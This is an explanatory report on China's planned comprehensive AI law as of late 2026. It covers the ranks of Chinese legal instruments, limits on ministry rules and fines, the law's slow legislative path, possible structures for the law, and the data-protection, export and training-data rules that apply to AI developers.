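# China's planned AI law and the six areas of rules it may bring together

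## How China makes laws, and how the AI law reached the 2026 agenda

China's government plans to write a comprehensive national law on artificial intelligence (AI). Official texts call it "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence". Caixin reported on 4 November 2026, in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, that China still had no unified national legislation on AI. Regulators instead use older laws on data and cybersecurity, rules issued by one or more ministries, and technical standards.

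In May 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, promised in its annual work plan to speed up work on the comprehensive AI law. According to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026), the cabinet also promised better legislation on data, computing power, algorithms, data property rights, cybersecurity and supply-chain security. Regulators already do much of what they want in these six areas through ministry rules, so the case for a statute depends on what those rules cannot do.

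### The ranks of rules

The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets out most of the process for making laws. Two bodies pass national laws. The National People's Congress (NPC), the full legislature, meets once a year and makes the "basic laws" on crime, civil matters and state institutions. Its Standing Committee meets throughout the year and passes most other laws.

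Administrative regulations rank one step below laws. The State Council adopts them and the premier signs them, either to implement a law or to deal with matters within the State Council's own constitutional powers. Ministry rules rank below these regulations and are the quickest of the three to make, because a ministry's leadership meeting adopts them and its head signs them. Ministries, commissions, the central bank and several other agencies may issue them, and a 2023 amendment by the legislature made it possible for further bodies to do so, according to NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023). When a subject falls under two or more departments, as AI usually does, the departments must either issue a joint rule or ask the State Council for an administrative regulation.

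The Legislation Law does not cover technical standards. Under separate legislation on standardisation, companies must follow mandatory standards and may choose whether to follow recommended ones. In practice, though, a regulator may use a recommended standard to judge whether a company has met a legal duty.

| Type of rule | Who makes it | New duties for companies | New licences | Penalties it can create |
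|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | NPC or its Standing Committee | Yes | Yes | All kinds, including detention |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Yes, outside subjects reserved for laws | Yes, where no law has created one | All except those restricting personal freedom |
| Ministry rule | Ministries and similar agencies | Only with a basis in a higher rule or a State Council decision or order | No | Warnings, notices of criticism and capped fines, where no law or administrative regulation exists |
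| Technical standard | Standards authorities | Only if mandatory, or if a binding rule relies on it | No | None |

Only a law passed by the legislature can govern the subjects listed in Article 11, which include crimes, the taking of private property, litigation, the "basic civil system" and the basic systems of the economy and foreign trade. The legislature can authorize the State Council to regulate some of these subjects for up to five years, but never criminal punishment or the restriction of personal freedom. A fundamental new form of ownership, for example in data, would plausibly be part of the basic civil system, in which case no ministry could create it. This is an inference from the list, and no official has applied it to the AI law.

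Rank also determines which rule applies when two conflict. A law overrides an administrative regulation, which overrides a ministry rule. Two ministry rules have equal rank, so the State Council has to choose between them when they contradict each other. When provisions from the same lawmaking body conflict, a special provision overrides a general one and a newer provision overrides an older one. These two tests give opposite answers when a new general provision in one law contradicts an old special provision in another. If it is unclear which should apply, the Standing Committee decides. A comprehensive AI law could raise this problem because it would be newer than China's data and cybersecurity statutes and, on many points, more general. When submitting the draft, its sponsor would have to explain any inconsistency with existing laws and propose a way to resolve it.

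### What a ministry cannot do on its own

The main restriction on ministries is Article 91 of the Legislation Law, which bars them from reducing anyone's rights, adding to anyone's obligations or enlarging their own powers without a basis in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. A decision by the State Council, China's cabinet, is enough, and the cabinet can issue one without going to the legislature. But a ministry still needs a basis in one of these higher texts to impose a wholly new duty on AI developers.

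Ministries cannot create licences. Under the Administrative Licensing Law, a national licensing requirement must come from a law or, where no law has created one, from the State Council. Ministries may then specify how the licence works. This limit probably helps explain why Chinese AI regulation relies so heavily on filing, in which a company submits details of an algorithm or service to a regulator. Filing is not formally a licence, but in practice it can decide whether a service may launch.

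The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) limits the penalties a ministry can set. If a law or administrative regulation already punishes some conduct, a ministry may fill in the details, but only for the same conduct, with the same types of penalty and within the same range. If no law or administrative regulation exists on the matter, the ministry may create only warnings, notices of criticism and fines up to a ceiling that the State Council sets. It may not create penalties such as suspending a licence, confiscating earnings or closing a business.

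The State Council's *国务院关于进一步贯彻实施《中华人民共和国行政处罚法》的通知* (2021), a notice on applying the penalty law, caps the fines a ministry can set in its own rules at 100,000 yuan, roughly 14,000 US dollars. The cap rises to 200,000 yuan where a violation has harmed people's life or health, or financial security. A ministry needs the State Council's approval to go higher. Even below the cap, its fine may not exceed what a law or administrative regulation imposes for similar conduct. These fines are meant to be temporary. A ministry may set them first when the need is urgent, but if they have to continue after some time, it should ask for a law or an administrative regulation to replace them.

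In February 2024 the State Council issued guidelines that further limited the fines lower-level rulemakers can set, according to Global Law Office's *A Plausible Administrative Effort To Constrain The Discretionary Power* (2024). Rulemakers may not add a fine for a violation if the higher law sets none. The maximum fine may be no more than ten times the minimum, except in fields such as health and financial security. Rulemakers must also review existing fines every five years.

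A fine of 100,000 yuan is trivial for a large AI company, so a regulator who wants a serious penalty has to tie the AI rule to an older statute that already punishes the same conduct. Someone who misuses personal data through an AI model has broken a law that carries heavy fines, but a developer who skips a safety test that no statute requires may face little penalty. A comprehensive law could fill such gaps by creating licences and large fines and by placing duties on developers without relying on older statutes. It could also divide powers between ministries that now share the field as equals. It is not known whether its drafters intend any of this.

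### How a bill becomes law

A government bill normally starts in a ministry and goes to the State Council for approval before it reaches the legislature. For example, a State Council executive meeting discussed and provisionally approved a draft revision of the central bank law on 21 May 2026, after which the draft was to go to the Standing Committee, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm (2026). The NPC's own committees, the supreme court, several other bodies and any ten members of the Standing Committee may also submit bills.

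Under the Legislation Law, the draft then goes through three readings, each at a separate meeting of the Standing Committee. At the first, the sponsor explains the draft and members discuss it in groups. Before the second, the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee revises the text and reports to members on the changes and the main disputed points. At the third, it reports on the results of the whole review. The law passes if a simple majority of all Standing Committee members vote for it. NPC Observer, a website that tracks the legislature, calls the president's signature a formality because the president has no veto. After each meeting, the Standing Committee normally publishes the draft for at least 30 days of public comment, although its leadership can decide otherwise.

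A bill can pass after two readings if the parties broadly agree, and a narrow amendment or an emergency measure may need only one. Lawmakers gave the law against cross-border corruption, for example, its first reading at the session that opened on 25 August 2026, which Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) covered, and adopted it at the next session, on 6 November. An AI law is unlikely to pass that quickly because it would affect the responsibilities of many ministries. If serious disagreement holds up a bill's review for two years, the Standing Committee's leadership may end the process.

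Chinese law places lawmaking under the leadership of the Communist Party. In its 2026 plan, the Standing Committee commits to referring major legislative projects, and major problems that arise in drafting, to the Party's central leadership. The published procedure therefore shows the steps a bill must pass through, but it is much less useful for predicting when someone will decide to start them.

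### The AI law's path since 2023

China's plans for an AI law predate the 2026 announcements. According to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), the State Council "quietly announced" a few months after ChatGPT appeared that it would work toward drafting an AI law. It listed a draft in its 2023 and 2024 plans. The law firm Akin reported in *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) that the government intended to submit the draft to the Standing Committee that year, and that the text was not public. The year ended without a bill. In its 2025 plan, the State Council replaced the named draft law with looser wording about AI legislation.

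The government listed the AI law by name twice, but the bill did not advance. This is unusual, because most bills listed by name do. Of the 16 draft laws due to go to the Standing Committee under the 2025 plan, ADVANT Nctm counted only four still pending in 2026.

Deputies to the NPC kept asking for an AI law. They submitted 268 legislative proposals in 2025, and the legislature's committees reported on them at the end of the year. In *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, Changhao Wei said in February 2026 that he would skip recurring proposals on which the previous year's reports gave no meaningful update, including the AI law. The responses to other proposals give some idea of how to read official language on the subject. When deputies asked for a law on the low-altitude economy, meaning drones and other aircraft that fly below 1,000 metres, regulators agreed "in principle"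 but said the industry was still in transition and other countries had no mature experience to draw on. The committee recommended that agencies "strengthen research" and make proposals at the appropriate time, a phrase Wei calls formulaic.

A month later, on 9 March 2026, the Standing Committee used very similar words about the AI law in its yearly work report to the full legislature. It promised further research on AI legislation, which it listed separately from the laws it planned to enact, China Daily reported. Xu Anbiao, a member of the Standing Committee, told the Global Times (2026) that AI legislation was a difficult problem worldwide and needed to balance regulating the technology with safeguarding it. On 12 March the justice minister, He Rong, said the government would accelerate its research on legislation for AI and the low-altitude economy. Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative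 research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) quoted no promise of a draft.

Both 2026 work plans came out on 11 May. The state news agency Xinhua led its summary, *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026), with road traffic, teachers, social assistance, healthcare and childcare, and left AI out of the priorities it selected. The State Council's plan went further on AI than the other plan, with a commitment to speed up comprehensive legislation. The vice minister of justice, Wu Zeng, repeated the commitment at a press conference on 27 May but restored the word "research", saying the government would speed up researching and advancing comprehensive AI legislation, according to Ji Chenghai 冀成海 (2026), in *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*.

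In the most recent official statement, on 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, promised to speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation and build the main framework of an AI legal system, but gave no date. Caixin's account does not mention research this time. That may reflect progress, or it may equally reflect a different speaker from a different agency.

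### What "preparatory" means

The NPC Standing Committee controls the legislative calendar, and it is much more cautious in its plan than the cabinet is. Its *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026) sorts projects into three groups. Fifteen bills were already under review or due to continue, and three of those had passed by the time of publication. Another 19 were due for a first reading during the year. The remaining projects, including AI, are "preparatory".

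AI legislation also ranks low within that group. The Standing Committee first names 22 specific laws to write or amend, from a telecommunications law to a revision of the Blood Donation Law. It then adds, in general terms, legislative projects on the fiscal and tax system, support for agriculture, cyberbullying and the healthy development of AI. It does not use the title "Artificial Intelligence Law". For the whole group, "relevant parties" are to continue research and drafting, and the Standing Committee will schedule a review as circumstances permit, but no one is committed to submitting a bill in 2026.

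Preparatory projects sometimes move quickly. A revision of the Lawyers Law was in the same group, and lawmakers were reviewing a draft by August. The cyberbullying project is a closer comparison because the plan lists it in the same sentence as AI. On 29 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and public-facing AI services, published a draft cyberbullying law that also covers abuse carried out with AI, according to AsiaOne's *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse* (2026). The cyberbullying law therefore had a public text and a known drafter within three months of the plan's release, while the AI law had neither as of early December.

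The Standing Committee may also add bills during the year where Party decisions require them, including on national security and on "new quality productive forces", the official term for growth through advanced technology. A Party decision could therefore move the AI law out of the preparatory group at short notice. That had not happened by the session that closed on 6 November. According to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), lawmakers adopted laws on corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctic activities, and ratified an agreement to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Lawmakers are meanwhile working AI rules into other laws. The draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that they reviewed in August has a chapter on autonomous vehicles.

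The Standing Committee usually meets about every two months. Even if the government submitted an AI bill to the next session, three ordinary readings would take until the spring of 2027. Before submission, a State Council meeting would probably approve the text, or a ministry would publish a draft for comment. Neither step was public by early December 2026, so passage after spring 2027 looks more likely.

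### Who would write it

No official has named the drafter. The Ministry of Justice is the most obvious candidate because it serves as the cabinet's legislative affairs department, which the Legislation Law requires to organise the drafting of important laws on public administration. Wu Zeng listed the Arbitration Law and the State Council's regulations on industrial and supply-chain security among the texts the ministry had recently led. The CAC has the most experience of regulating AI services, and the NDRC has now spoken for the project in public, so either could supply much of the content.

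Alternatively, Article 57 allows the legislature's own committees or staff to organise the drafting of a law that is "comprehensive or fundamental" in nature, and to bring in outside experts or commission a research institution to do the work. In November, Wang described the AI law in very similar words. The similarity may be a coincidence of official vocabulary, but it means the legislature could take over the drafting without any change to the rules.

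## What the official plan says about the six areas

The State Council commits to an AI law in a single sentence in the preface to its 2026 legislative work plan, ahead of the list of projects that ministries are to draft. It first says it will improve AI governance and speed up comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI. It then says it will speed up improvements to legislation that safeguards the "common elements" of AI and regulates its key uses. The six areas appear only in this second part, as examples of common elements.

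The Chinese wording below comes from an interview with two legal scholars, Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin, in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026).

| Chinese term | Close translation | What the wording implies |
|---|---|---|
| 加快推进 | speed up and push forward | Applies to the comprehensive legislation |
| 综合性立法 | comprehensive legislation | Could be one law or several, because Chinese nouns do not mark number |
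| 加快完善 | speed up the improvement of | Applies to the common elements and key uses |
| 共性要素 | common elements | What AI systems need whatever their use |
| 数据、算力、算法 | data, computing capacity, algorithms | The technical inputs |
| 产权 | property rights | Wider than intellectual property |
| 网络安全、供应链安全 | cybersecurity, supply-chain security | "Cybersecurity" is literally "network security" |
| 等 | such as, and so on | Probably leaves the list open |
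| 重点应用场景 | key application scenarios | Particular uses, as opposed to common elements |

English versions tend to lose the difference between the two verbs. Chinese officials normally "push forward" a project that is still to be finished, and "improve" (*wanshan*) a body of rules that already exists in some form. The State Council therefore seems to treat the comprehensive law as something to create, and legislation on the six areas as something to repair and extend. This inference is tentative because it rests only on how officials ordinarily use two verbs.

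The sentence puts the "key application scenarios" in the same task as the six areas. Three agencies issued a policy document on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) at about the same time, and it gives an idea of what the phrase covers. It lists 19 scenarios, including scientific research, manufacturing, transport, finance and healthcare, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. Legislation on AI would thus cover the common elements across all systems and the uses sector by sector.

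### Why "property rights" is wider than "intellectual property"

English versions of the plan differ on the fourth area. The translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) uses "intellectual property rights", as does Sun (2026) in the AI regulation newsletter *Ctrl+AI+Reg*. MLex uses "data property rights". The Chinese term is simply *chanquan* (产权), "property rights". Intellectual property is *zhishi chanquan* (知识产权), but the plan's sentence does not include *zhishi* ("knowledge").

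The difference matters because much of the data that AI developers want falls outside intellectual property. A factory's temperature readings, for example, are not an original work that copyright would protect, but the factory may still want a legal right to use them, sell access to them and stop others from taking them. Someone who reads "intellectual property" will expect rules on copyright and patents and miss the question of who holds rights in data. "Data property rights" would lead readers to overlook copyright and patents, and it would also mean that data appears twice in the State Council's list of six areas.

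Other official documents from 2026 use both terms. On 26 November the National Data Administration, the agency for data policy, published draft opinions that would apply the "data property rights system" (数据产权制度) to the use of data in AI, Xinhua reported. The State Council's plan for intellectual property up to 2030 uses the narrower term. But it also proposes exploring rules for "data intellectual property", according to 劳动报's *AI知识产权保护写入“十五五”规划* (2026), so some rights in data may come under that heading.

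The State Council may have used the short word loosely and meant mainly intellectual property. The projects in its plan that come closest to this area concern chip designs and copyright, and none concerns data ownership. The wider translation is still safer because it includes the narrower meaning.

### The June 2026 reports of a single framework

In June 2026, a description circulated of the planned law as a single framework that would unite the six areas. The closest published account is *Surge in AI-related court cases* (Zhang, 2026), a South China Morning Post article of 14 June. It reported experts' warnings that the lack of a "unified legislative framework" was hampering China's efforts to handle a growing number of AI disputes. It also noted that the State Council had said in May it was working on "comprehensive legislation".

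The State Council mentions comprehensive legislation in one half of its sentence and the six areas in the other, without saying that the comprehensive law will cover those areas. The experts said that China lacks a unified framework for all six, but the two statements together do not show that the State Council is writing one.

The word "unified" adds to the confusion. When Caixin wrote in November that China had no unified AI legislation, the Chinese phrase was 全国统一的人工智能专门立法, roughly "nationally uniform legislation specifically on AI". A law could meet that description by applying nationwide and dealing only with AI, without replacing the existing rules on data or cybersecurity.

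The main case in Zhang's article also gives reason to doubt that merging the six areas would solve the courts' problem. A financial technology company in Hangzhou employed a worker to check the accuracy of AI models' answers. It told him that AI could replace him, and fired him when he refused a demotion and a pay cut. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ruled against the company, because replacing him to save money was not the "material change in objective circumstances" that the law requires for such a dismissal. The dispute was about employment law, which is not one of the six areas. A comprehensive AI law or a rule on the use of AI at work might deal with it, but combining the rules on data, chips and algorithms would not.

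### Three ways to read the sentence

The plan's wording is compatible with at least three arrangements.

The most ambitious option is a single code that would combine the rules on all six areas and replace the laws that now contain them. China has done this in civil law with the Civil Code, which took effect in 2021 and replaced nine earlier laws, including those on contracts, property and marriage.

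A more modest arrangement is a general law alongside separate legislation. The general law would set principles, divide responsibilities between agencies and perhaps create some duties for AI developers. Detailed rules on data, cybersecurity and the other areas would stay in their own laws and regulations. Any of these that are national laws would have the same legal rank as the general law, though lawyers might describe them as lying "beneath" it.

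The least ambitious option is a loosely coordinated set of rules. Each ministry would improve the rules in its own area, the State Council would keep them roughly consistent, and the comprehensive law would come late or contain little. This is close to the current approach. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* describes how regulators have added rules one at a time, each aimed at a particular technology, use or risk.

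### What the list of projects shows

After the preface, the State Council lists the bills and regulations it intends to work on and names the drafting agency for the main ones. An AI law is not among the 14 bills due to go to the NPC Standing Committee in 2026, which include a new Financial Law and revisions of the laws on water, prices, customs and teachers. It is also not among the 28 other bills that ministries are preparing for later submission, which include a Pharmacist Law and a Detention Center Law.

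A law missing from the State Council's list may still be planned. China IP Law Update noted that the Trademark Law was missing, then added a correction after Changhao Wei pointed out that it was in the Standing Committee's plan. The same explanation is less convincing for the AI law, because the Standing Committee's plan lists AI only as a preparatory project. The end of the State Council's list also leaves room for urgent projects on "new productive forces" and national security, and for anything else the Party's Central Committee assigns.

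Several of the six areas have their own projects. The State Council does not sort its projects by area, so the grouping in this table is inferred from the project titles.

| Area | Closest projects in the State Council's 2026 plan | Status in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Data | None by name | |
| Computing capacity | None by name | |
| Algorithms | None by name, though revised measures on internet information services may affect them | On the main list |
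| Property rights | Revised regulations on chip layout designs | On the main list |
| | Revised regulations implementing the Copyright Law | In preparation |
| Cybersecurity | Regulations on classified protection, which set security duties by the importance of a network | In preparation |
| | Law on preventing cybercrime | In preparation |
| Supply-chain security | Regulations on the security of industrial and supply chains | On the main list |
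| | Revised regulations on importing and exporting technology | In preparation |

This is evidence against a single code, at least in the near future. Different bodies are drafting the three regulations on the main list. The Ministry of Justice and the China Law Society, an official body for legal scholars and practitioners, are drafting the one on supply chains, and the intellectual property agency is drafting the one on chip layouts. The CAC is drafting the one on internet services with the industry and public security ministries. If the State Council were about to merge these subjects into one law, it would have little reason to have separate teams draft separate regulations first. All the projects in the table except the cybercrime bill are administrative regulations, which the State Council can finish whether or not the AI law makes progress.

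A supporter of the single-code reading could fairly object that China often legislates in pieces before it codifies. The Civil Code, for example, came after decades of separate laws on contracts, property and liability. The list shows what ministries are doing in 2026, and it cannot rule out a code in the 2030s.

The list is much less useful for telling whether China plans a general law or a loose set of rules, because ministries would carry on with separate projects under either arrangement. The table's lack of named projects on data, computing capacity and algorithms is not decisive either. The State Council may be saving those subjects for the comprehensive law, or agencies may expect to handle them through ministry rules and policy documents, which the State Council's list does not cover. One such document is the draft opinions on data from November, which contain 12 measures on subjects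 such as paying for data and assigning liability when data changes hands. Because the opinions are a policy document, the National Data Administration did not have to wait for an AI law.

### What the NDRC has said since

The NDRC has since described the project twice. At a press conference on 31 July 2026, its spokesman, Jiang Yi, promised to speed up the legislative process for the "AI Law" (人工智能法), according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). Chinese statutes ordinarily have titles in this form, and the term is more definite than "comprehensive legislation", which could mean a package of several texts. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報 also reports, in *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*, that Jiang spoke of an AI law at the event and promised to improve "key institutional frameworks". Neither report connects the law to the six areas.

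On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, divided the work in the same way as the May plan, but more explicitly. According to Caixin, Wang said the government would "on the one hand" sum up China's experience of governing AI and speed up "basic, comprehensive" legislation. "On the other hand", it would speed up improvements to legislation on common elements and key uses, and establish safety standards and ethical norms covering the whole life cycle of AI.

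Wang named only data, computing capacity and algorithms as common elements, followed by the same open-ended "and so on". Wang left out property rights, cybersecurity and supply-chain security. These are the last three items in the May list, so Wang may have shortened it for a spoken answer. But the three areas Wang named are the ones with no project of their own in the State Council's plan, and Wang put them with the separate legislation. This weakens the idea that the State Council left them off its list because the comprehensive law would absorb them.

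Wang also said that the comprehensive legislation would build the "four beams and eight pillars" (四梁八柱) of a system of AI laws and regulations. This common official metaphor, taken from traditional timber buildings, refers to a main structure. Other laws and regulations would presumably supply the detail. The metaphor fits a general law best, because a single code would contain most of the system itself, and the metaphor also suggests that the NDRC wants more than loose coordination between ministries.

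A general law with separate legislation around it is therefore the most likely reading of official statements up to early December 2026. The loose set of rules is the main alternative, mostly because China will continue to have it for as long as the general law is delayed, and less because any official has described it as the goal. A single code looks unlikely for now.

The general law could still change the six areas considerably without absorbing them. The government routinely adjusts many older texts together. Ji Chenghai reported that Wu Zeng, the vice minister of justice, said in May that seven batches of changes had amended 58 laws and regulations and repealed 28. An AI law could come with a similar batch that brings the data and cybersecurity rules into line with it but keeps them as separate texts. When an official draft appears, its closing provisions will be worth reading first,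 because a code would have to repeal the laws it replaces, while a general law would leave them in force.

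## Data: personal information, data security and training material

Anyone who builds or runs an AI system in China already has to follow two national data laws, both passed in 2021. The Personal Information Protection Law covers information about people. The Data Security Law covers all kinds of data and sets the strictest duties for handling data that could affect national security or the economy. The State Council's Network Data Security Management Regulations, which took effect on 1 January 2025, add detail to both laws. Both laws predate ChatGPT, and neither has a rule on training a model. The regulations have one short article on generative AI.

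### What counts as personal information, and when a company may use it

DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) provides an English text of the first law. The law defines personal information as any recorded information related to an identified or identifiable person. This includes a photograph, or a chat log that could be traced to a user's account. Information falls outside the law only after it has been anonymised so that the person can't be identified and the process can't be reversed. Replacing names with codes is not enough if someone with the key can undo it.

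A company needs one of seven legal grounds to collect, store or use personal information. Consent is the main one. Others cover contracts with the person concerned, staff management, legal duties, emergencies and news reporting. A company may also use information that is already lawfully public, within a "reasonable scope", unless the person clearly refuses. The last ground covers any other circumstances that laws or administrative regulations provide for. The Chinese list has no equivalent of the "legitimate interests" ground in EU law, which developers in Europe often rely on to train models.

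Consent must be informed, voluntary and explicit, and a company must ask again if it changes the purpose for which it uses the information. It cannot refuse service to people who say no, unless it needs their information to provide the service. A chatbot company therefore probably cannot require users to consent to training, because it can answer a question without training on it.

A company needs "separate consent" to process sensitive information, meaning the person agrees specifically to that one use. Sensitive information includes health, religion, bank accounts, a person's movements, biometric data such as faces, and anything about a child under 14, for whom a parent or guardian must consent. A company must also carry out an impact assessment before it processes sensitive information, automates decisions about people, passes their data to another company or sends it abroad. The assessment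 covers whether the processing is lawful and necessary, how it could affect people, and whether the safeguards match the risk.

Some duties apply mainly once a system is running. If a bank uses an AI model to reject a loan application, for example, the applicant can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made by software alone. A shopping app that uses personal data to set prices may not charge customers unreasonably different prices, and one that personalises its advertising must let them opt out.

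Companies' data protection duties depend partly on how many people's data they hold. Reed Smith's *China simplifies compliance for small scale personal information handlers* (2026) describes lighter rules, in force since 1 September, for companies that hold data on fewer than 100,000 people. They can use tick-box forms and need to audit themselves only once every five years, while companies with data on more than 10 million people must audit themselves at least every two years. The lighter rules may help a start-up that sells software to factories, but are unlikely to help one that trains on text from the open web, which would mention far more than 100,000 people. Regulators can also order an outside audit, for instance after a leak that affects more than a million people, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Data Privacy and Cybersecurity 2025 Year in Review* (2026).

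### Important data

The Data Security Law (English text in DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021) grades data by the harm that altering, leaking or misusing it could cause. "Important data" ranks above ordinary data. "Core" data, which concerns matters such as national security and the lifelines of the economy, ranks highest.

The 2025 regulations define important data more precisely. In Sabio's (2024) translation, *Regulation on Network Data Security Management*, it is data from a specific field, group or region, or of a certain precision and scale, that may directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health and safety if leaked or misused. Ministries and regions then draw up their own catalogues of important data. The Beijing Municipal Government's 2026 list for data exports includes examples from the car industry, such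 as data for unlocking or starting vehicles remotely and supply-chain data above a certain scale.

Companies that hold important data must put a named manager in charge of its security and assess the risks every year. Under measures in force since 20 August 2026, regulators can make a company stop processing important data if it fails to correct a danger to national security or the public interest, according to the CAC's announcement. Some of the same rules, including the one on a security manager, also apply to a company without important data if it has personal information on more than 10 million people, a number that a popular chatbot can easily reach.

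### Maximum fines

| Breach | Usual maximum | Maximum in serious cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful processing of personal information | 1 million yuan, if the company refuses to correct it | 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue |
| Failure to protect data or assess the risks to important data | 500,000 yuan | 2 million yuan |
| Unlawful export of important data | 1 million yuan | 10 million yuan |
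| Breach of the rules on core data that endangers national interests | 10 million yuan | 10 million yuan, plus possible criminal charges |
| Poor security for generative AI training data | Warning and loss of illegal income | 1 million yuan |

The last row comes from the 2025 regulations. Its maximum fine of 1 million yuan is ten times the usual cap on fines that a ministry can create in its own rules, but it is still small next to the penalties for misusing personal information. A company with revenue of 10 billion yuan could be fined 500 million yuan for a grave breach of the Personal Information Protection Law. Regulators can also suspend a business under either law or the regulations, which a large developer may fear more than the 2025 fine.

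People can also sue for harm. The company then has to prove that it was not at fault, and prosecutors can bring a case on behalf of many people.

### Sending data abroad

An AI company often collects data in one country and trains or repairs its model in another. The CAC set the current thresholds for exports in March 2024, in rules translated by Hao (2024), in *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows*. An exporter can work through them in this order:

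1. Check what the data contains. Data with no personal information or important data needs none of the three export procedures. The same is true of personal information that a company collected abroad and brought to China only for processing, provided that it adds no Chinese personal information or important data.
2. Look for important data. Exporting any amount requires a security assessment by the CAC. Companies must identify and declare important data, but they do not need this assessment if no authority has notified them that the data is important or published it as such.
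3. Check who is exporting. Operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power grids, need a security assessment to export any personal information, unless an exemption applies.
4. Look for an exemption. The main ones cover transfers needed for a contract with the person, such as a flight booking, for managing staff, or in an emergency. Free-trade zones may also publish a "negative list", and companies there can export anything that is not on it without the three procedures.
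5. Count the people whose information has gone abroad since 1 January, with a separate total for sensitive information.

| Personal information exported since 1 January | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 100,000 people, none of it sensitive | None of the three |
| 100,000 to just under 1 million people, none of it sensitive | Standard contract or certification |
| Sensitive information on fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
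| Non-sensitive information on 1 million people or more | Security assessment |
| Sensitive information on 10,000 people or more | Security assessment |

For a standard contract, the exporter and the foreign recipient sign terms the CAC has written. Certification, in which a professional body examines the exporter, became available under new measures on 1 January 2026. CMS's *China issues Measures for the Certification of the Cross-Border Transfer* (2025) suggests certification suits companies that repeatedly send data to several recipients. Certificates and security assessments both last three years. Companies may not split data into smaller batches to avoid an assessment. Whichever procedure applies, companies must tell people about the transfer, obtain any consent the law requires and assess the impact.

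Suppose a chatbot company in Chengdu sends chat logs to engineers in Singapore, who use them to improve its model. By September it has sent 3 million conversations from 640,000 users. The thresholds are based on the number of people, and under Beijing's list each person counts once, so the total is 640,000. The contract exemption probably does not apply, because users can chat without their logs going abroad. If the logs contained nothing sensitive, the company could choose between a standard contract and certification.

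People tell chatbots about their health, so chatbot companies may reach the sensitive-data threshold before they have exported the data of a million people. If a company exported the chat logs of 640,000 users and one in 64 had mentioned their health, the logs would hold sensitive information on 10,000 people and the company would need a security assessment.

### Duties on training data

In 2023, the CAC and six other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI that directly address training. Article 7, available in English in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, requires providers to use data and underlying models from lawful sources and to respect intellectual property. To use personal information, they need consent or another ground in a law or administrative regulation. They must also take effective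 measures to improve the quality of training data, including its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity.

The agencies' April 2023 draft was stricter. According to the Library of Congress (2023), it made providers responsible for the legitimacy of the sources of their training data, and the final version dropped that wording. The agencies also removed a provision on fines. As with other ministry rules, any large fine has to come from another law. Providers must still explain the source, scale and type of their training data to inspectors, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023).

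Technical standards set more detailed rules. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated one of them as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*. It includes procedures for keeping personal information out of training data unless the developer has explicit permission. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they release models. Another standard, on the security of pre-training and fine-tuning data, took effect on 1 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standard*. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* notes that the draft of this standard treated political censorship as part of safety. Developers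 may therefore have to filter the same dataset for both personal information and criticism of the Communist Party.

### Why consent and deletion fit training badly

Consent works when a company knows whose information it has and how it wants to use it. In April 2026, for example, there was a public outcry in China over a company that had turned a former employee into a digital avatar that kept working. The company could have asked the employee for consent. Wu Xuan, a legal scholar at Shanghai Normal University, told Procuratorate Daily, the prosecutors' newspaper, that a worker's face, voiceprint and distinctive way of speaking are personal information, so collecting them requires consent.

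A developer who collects billions of web pages cannot ask everyone mentioned in them for consent. The legal ground for using public information might help, but nobody has settled whether training a commercial model falls within a "reasonable scope". Someone who posts on a forum probably expects other people to read the post. A developer can argue that training does that person little harm, since the model learns from millions of posts and rarely repeats any one of them. But people can hardly refuse a use they do not know about. If the use has a major influence on their rights, the developer needs consent even though the information is public.

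The 2025 regulations partly address collecting data from the web. A company that uses automated tools must assess the effect on the websites it visits and delete or anonymise unnecessary personal information that it could not avoid collecting. This favours cleaning the data before training, when a developer can still find and remove individual records.

Personal information is much harder to delete once a model has been trained on it. People can demand deletion when they withdraw consent or when a company has processed their information unlawfully. But training adjusts billions of numbers in the model, called weights, and each example slightly changes many of them, so no one can simply look up a person's record and remove it. The surest method is to retrain the model without that person's data, which would cost far too much to do for every request.

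The Personal Information Protection Law limits this duty in two ways. Withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful, including the original training. And if deletion is technically hard, the company may keep the information as long as it stops all processing except storage and protection. How much this second exception helps depends on whether a trained model still contains personal information. If it doesn't, the company can delete the record from its dataset and keep offering the model. Otherwise, running the model might count as processing, in which case the company would have to take it offline.

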